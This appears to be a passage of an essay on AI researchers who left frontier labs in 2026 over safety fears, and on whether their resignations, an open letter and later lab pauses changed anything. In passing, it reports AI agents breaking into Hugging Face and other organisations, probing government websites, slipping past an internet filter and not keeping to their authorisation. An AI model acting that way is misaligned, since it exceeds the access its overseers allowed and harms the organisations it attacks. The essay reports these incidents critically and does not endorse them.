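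Coxon's account is mainly evidence of what his colleagues believed, since he didn't claim to have caught anyone doing wrong. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake. Mint reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he expected that it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew.

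His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Mint later put the figure at 125 million views. X can count the same person more than once, so the number of readers was probably smaller. The break-in must explain part of the response. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, had left in February saying the world was in "peril", and his warning drew no comparable response.

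Coxon's finances made him more believable at first. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. Someone who wanted to advertise Anthropic before the sale would have stayed until the shares vested. But Coxon had kept his OpenAI shares. At Stanford on 9 November he called them "blood money" and explained, "I like money, bro." After people ridiculed him, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). His remarks at Stanford made it easier for critics to call him a hypocrite, but his warning had already been public for two months.

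Coxon also asked other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He warned them not to use fear of OpenAI or China as an excuse to go faster, and said the labs should coordinate and perhaps pause for a while. Two of his former colleagues responded publicly almost at once, without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

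The two replies may have mattered as much as the resignation. Critics can dismiss someone who has left as disgruntled, but Hubinger was describing the state of his own work. Outsiders needed to hear from both, because Hubinger hadn't set out that week to address 100 million people and might never have reached them without Coxon.

In November Coxon said that a slide in Anthropic's investor presentation showed a major reason he left. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic* (2026) describes a curve showing how much more Anthropic's improved methods get from its computing power in pretraining. The curve runs to October 2026, so he was presumably referring to the part he had seen as an employee. The vertical axis has no numbers, and a footnote says the points are only illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thought the footnote made the chart meaningless, while a former Anthropic employee said it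 was ordinary legal language. Coxon wished he could discuss the real figures, but he had signed a confidentiality agreement. Two years after OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism, a researcher could denounce his former employer but still couldn't show the public his best evidence.

### What followed in politics and at Anthropic

Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's posts the next day, saying he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had already proposed in March to halt data centres, so Coxon may have affected the bill's timing more than his decision to introduce it. In October, at the speaker's request, Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering AI safety bills.

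Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He said he had become convinced of this over the previous few months because AI was advancing much faster now that it was helping to build its own successors, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what agents might do. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to 12 months, more capable misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

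Amodei didn't want companies to stop training models, but he thought even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then try to include China. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

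The timing is weak evidence that Coxon was responsible for this. Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July, and Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. A plan with three stages and a commitment to let in inspectors probably took longer than four days to prepare. Coxon may have influenced when Amodei published it, and he certainly increased interest in it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought Amodei could count on a good reception because of others' earlier efforts. He also mentioned a more cynical reading, that the essay was marketing for the coming share sale.

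The warnings and the essay also reinforced each other, so their effects on the public are hard to separate. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #81* that Coxon's post and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown caused the surge of attention to AI risk.

By Coxon's account, Anthropic had not changed course on what worried him most. On the company's first day of trading, he spoke to reporters outside its headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on AI systems that build their successors. He said Anthropic planned to start work on such systems as early as 2027 and should refuse to. He also said, "The only thing that will slow down the AI companies is political action." On that view, his resignation could help slow the race only if it led to laws. That same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for such laws and listed steps Anthropic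 had taken voluntarily.

### Robert O'Callahan and the other leavers

O'Callahan resigned from Google on 25 September. His team at Google DeepMind was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he worked on the design tools. Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'* reports that he found it practically impossible to move to a Google project that wouldn't speed up AI. He had also considered trying to influence events from inside, but didn't expect to achieve much. Infobae's *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026) reports that he thought his leaving would have a very small effect, since millions of people contribute to AI, but some effect because a few of his skills were rare.

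The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026) that Google declined to comment. None of these accounts mentions any change to the chip project, but if O'Callahan estimated his own importance correctly, nobody outside the team could see such a change.

thezvi described the resignation as part of a "preference cascade", in which people reveal a view they had kept quiet once they see others do so. O'Callahan said otherwise. He had chosen the date long before because of a backpacking trip with friends, and he wrote that his decision had nothing to do with the other viral resignations. Coxon probably explains why newspapers in Argentina, China and India wrote about a chip engineer in New Zealand, but that is a cascade of press coverage. O'Callahan's plans also complicate his case. He wants his future work to be "unambiguously pro-human", yet he intends to study how AI agents debug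 code and whether better tools would help them. Some of his admirers might call that capabilities work.

Other people left in 2026 for similar reasons. Bilal Chughtai, a safety engineer at Google DeepMind, said in August that he had resigned that summer because there might not be enough time left to avoid a catastrophe. Financial Express also lists Josh Engels of Google DeepMind, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Caitlin Kalinowski of OpenAI. At least three of the people who left that year, including Sharma and Alex Turner, had worked on safety. This pattern worries people who want cautious staff to stay, although journalists compiled the list from public resignations, so it omits anyone who left quietly.

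Turner tried collective action before resigning. He objected to Google's deal with the Pentagon, which he said had no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. More than 250 colleagues backed his petition, and he sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes both uses, but Turner replies that its commitments aren't binding. His campaign inside Google did not get what he wanted, and he announced his resignation in July. Leaving let him appeal to lawmakers, and he later submitted a statement for the Senate hearing on rogue AI, calling for whistleblower protection, rapid incident reports and liability for developers.

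### Signing a letter without leaving

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 drew much wider support than any resignation could. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 1,224 the next and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories wanted the American government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools for controlling how fast the most advanced AI improves as AI takes over more of the research. Companies would need such tools because each is under pressure not to slow down alone. Signing did not require agreeing that it was already time to slow down.

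This helped bring in people who would have rejected a stronger text. Neel Nanda, who in 2025 had expected public support for a ban to achieve little, signed because he thought it was obviously good to have the option of a slower pace. Others went further in their comments. Leo Gao wrote of a "deadly race", and Micah Carroll of OpenAI said an indefinite ban might become necessary. According to akrolsmir's copy of the list, 70 people left public comments, about one signatory in 16. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder.

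thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the wording was about as explicit as it could be without losing important names. Nate Soares found it "decent by the standards of 2024" but still too soft. He imagined engineers who thought a bridge might well collapse issuing a statement that it could bring dramatically better commutes. Soares is right that a reader could finish the letter without learning that many signatories fear extinction. Coxon's post six weeks later left no such doubt, and Coxon had signed the letter too.

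Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, but their managers hardly needed persuading. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language and that he had already discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials. So the letter is evidence of agreement within the labs more than of staff forcing their employers to act. Turner's petition, which asked Google for binding limits it hadn't offered, is a better test of staff pressure, and it failed. The 2024 exit terms show that a company can give way against its wishes, but that company was also facing embarrassing news stories.

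The letter was addressed to Washington, where it had poor results. President Trump refused to slow down. The incident channel with China is a small part of the mechanisms the signatories wanted, and the two governments had other reasons to create it.

Some people both signed the letter and resigned. At least four of the 867 people named on the first day (Coxon, O'Callahan, Chughtai and Engels) had left by the end of September or had already given notice. That is about 0.5%, so the letter was not the start of a mass departure. It gave people who were unsure whether to quit an easy way to find out how many colleagues shared their concern, which is also one purpose of the conditional pledge.

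### How freely current staff speak

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews in September with current and former lab employees about their personal views on extinction risk. thezvi says such interviews tend to be with former employees because current staff face cultural pressure and sometimes lack permission, especially at Anthropic.

That is one commentator's explanation, and others are possible. People who resign over safety are more likely than most to want an interview about it, and they have more free time. Current staff may also turn down interviews because they disagree with the interviewer. Measuring the pressure would require knowing how many current employees Palisade asked and why they refused.

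Hubinger and Marks, both at Anthropic, said publicly that their employer might be helping to build something that kills everyone. They would not have spoken so casually if Anthropic strictly forbade such statements. But both are senior safety researchers, and they were agreeing with a viral post, which is easier than being the first to speak. A junior engineer who works on the product may feel much less free to do so. A quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous on a letter that their own chief executives supported, which suggests that some staff do feel less free, although people also hide their names to avoid harassment by strangers.

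The difference between current and former staff matters for advice about quitting. If Palisade's interviewees spoke only because they had left, their resignations gave the public information it would not otherwise have had; if not, each lab lost a worried employee with no benefit to the public. Better protection for people who speak out, which the 13 signatories of 2024 asked for, would reduce the need to choose between speaking and staying.

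### The pauses of August and September

Both leading labs paused some of their work in 2026. The dates show why it is hard to give staff the credit.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish their letter |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations |
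| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts its largest planned training run |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces its own pauses |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent gets round limits on its internet access |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a much broader pause |

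OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning (training by rewards) for models it was preparing to release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Nolan reports that on that day OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the company's most capable public release. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

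Coxon's resignation can't have caused these pauses, because it came after them. The letter could have contributed. Nolan writes that the labs acted partly in response to rising concern among their staff, but she gives no evidence that anyone at either company would have decided differently without that concern. The companies cited the break-ins, which had also alarmed the staff. Since the break-ins plausibly explain both the letter and the pauses, the timing is weak evidence that the letter had an effect of its own.

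The September pause followed another incident, in which an agent in a training run slipped past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reports followed days later that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

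OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful. According to thezvi, by the start of October a legal advocacy group had sued it over the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general had subpoenaed it, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it would have wanted to avoid another break-in even if none of its staff feared extinction.

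Worried employees may still have influenced how the labs reacted. Someone has to notice an incident, decide that it matters and argue for stopping a valuable training run. A lab without such people might have fixed the filter and continued training. This kind of influence is the best argument for staying at a lab, but it leaves little public evidence. Researchers could look for it by comparing how labs with many worried staff and labs with few responded to similar incidents, or by reading the internal discussions before each pause.

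### Who does the work afterwards

The reports on Coxon, O'Callahan and Turner don't cover who took over their work, how worried their successors were or whether any project ran late. The closest thing here to turnover data is the former researcher's count of safety departures at OpenAI in 2024. That count leaves out new hires, so it can't show how well a lab replaces the cautious staff it loses. The example of a lab whose 50 worried researchers quit therefore remains hypothetical.

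Labs also lose important people for reasons unrelated to safety. Chang (2026) reported in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI in June. Six weeks later, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving after 27 years, and Demis Hassabis was giving up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Google's AI leadership shake-up puts Gemini execution and research retention under pressure*. A lab that expects to survive changes like these can survive one engineer's resignation. Moves like Shazeer's don't slow the industry much either, because the person keeps working elsewhere.

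Candidates who turn down a lab may influence it more than staff who leave. Amodei says he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name the practice just to seem a good fit, giving other companies a false idea of what recruits want. Amodei also has an interest in believing that working for Anthropic makes its rivals safer. Still, such a rejection can show a company what it must change to hire the next person, which a general appeal to quit doesn't do.

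Researchers may not keep whatever bargaining power they have. The conditional pledge's author thought there might be little time left in which a walkout would slow progress. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown told investors that the company's gains in training efficiency could speed up as Claude, its AI model, began to find improvements by itself, according to Infobae's account of the investor video. If that happens, losing a researcher could have little effect on a lab's progress. Automation could also increase staff's bargaining power for a while, because an engineer who supervises a hundred agents is harder to replace than one who writes code alone.

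Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so his influence never depended much on the company's need for his labour. He could tell the public what researchers say to each other about the danger. AI agents might eventually do his job, but they would be unlikely to resign over the danger, and a lab with fewer human researchers would have fewer people who could warn others.
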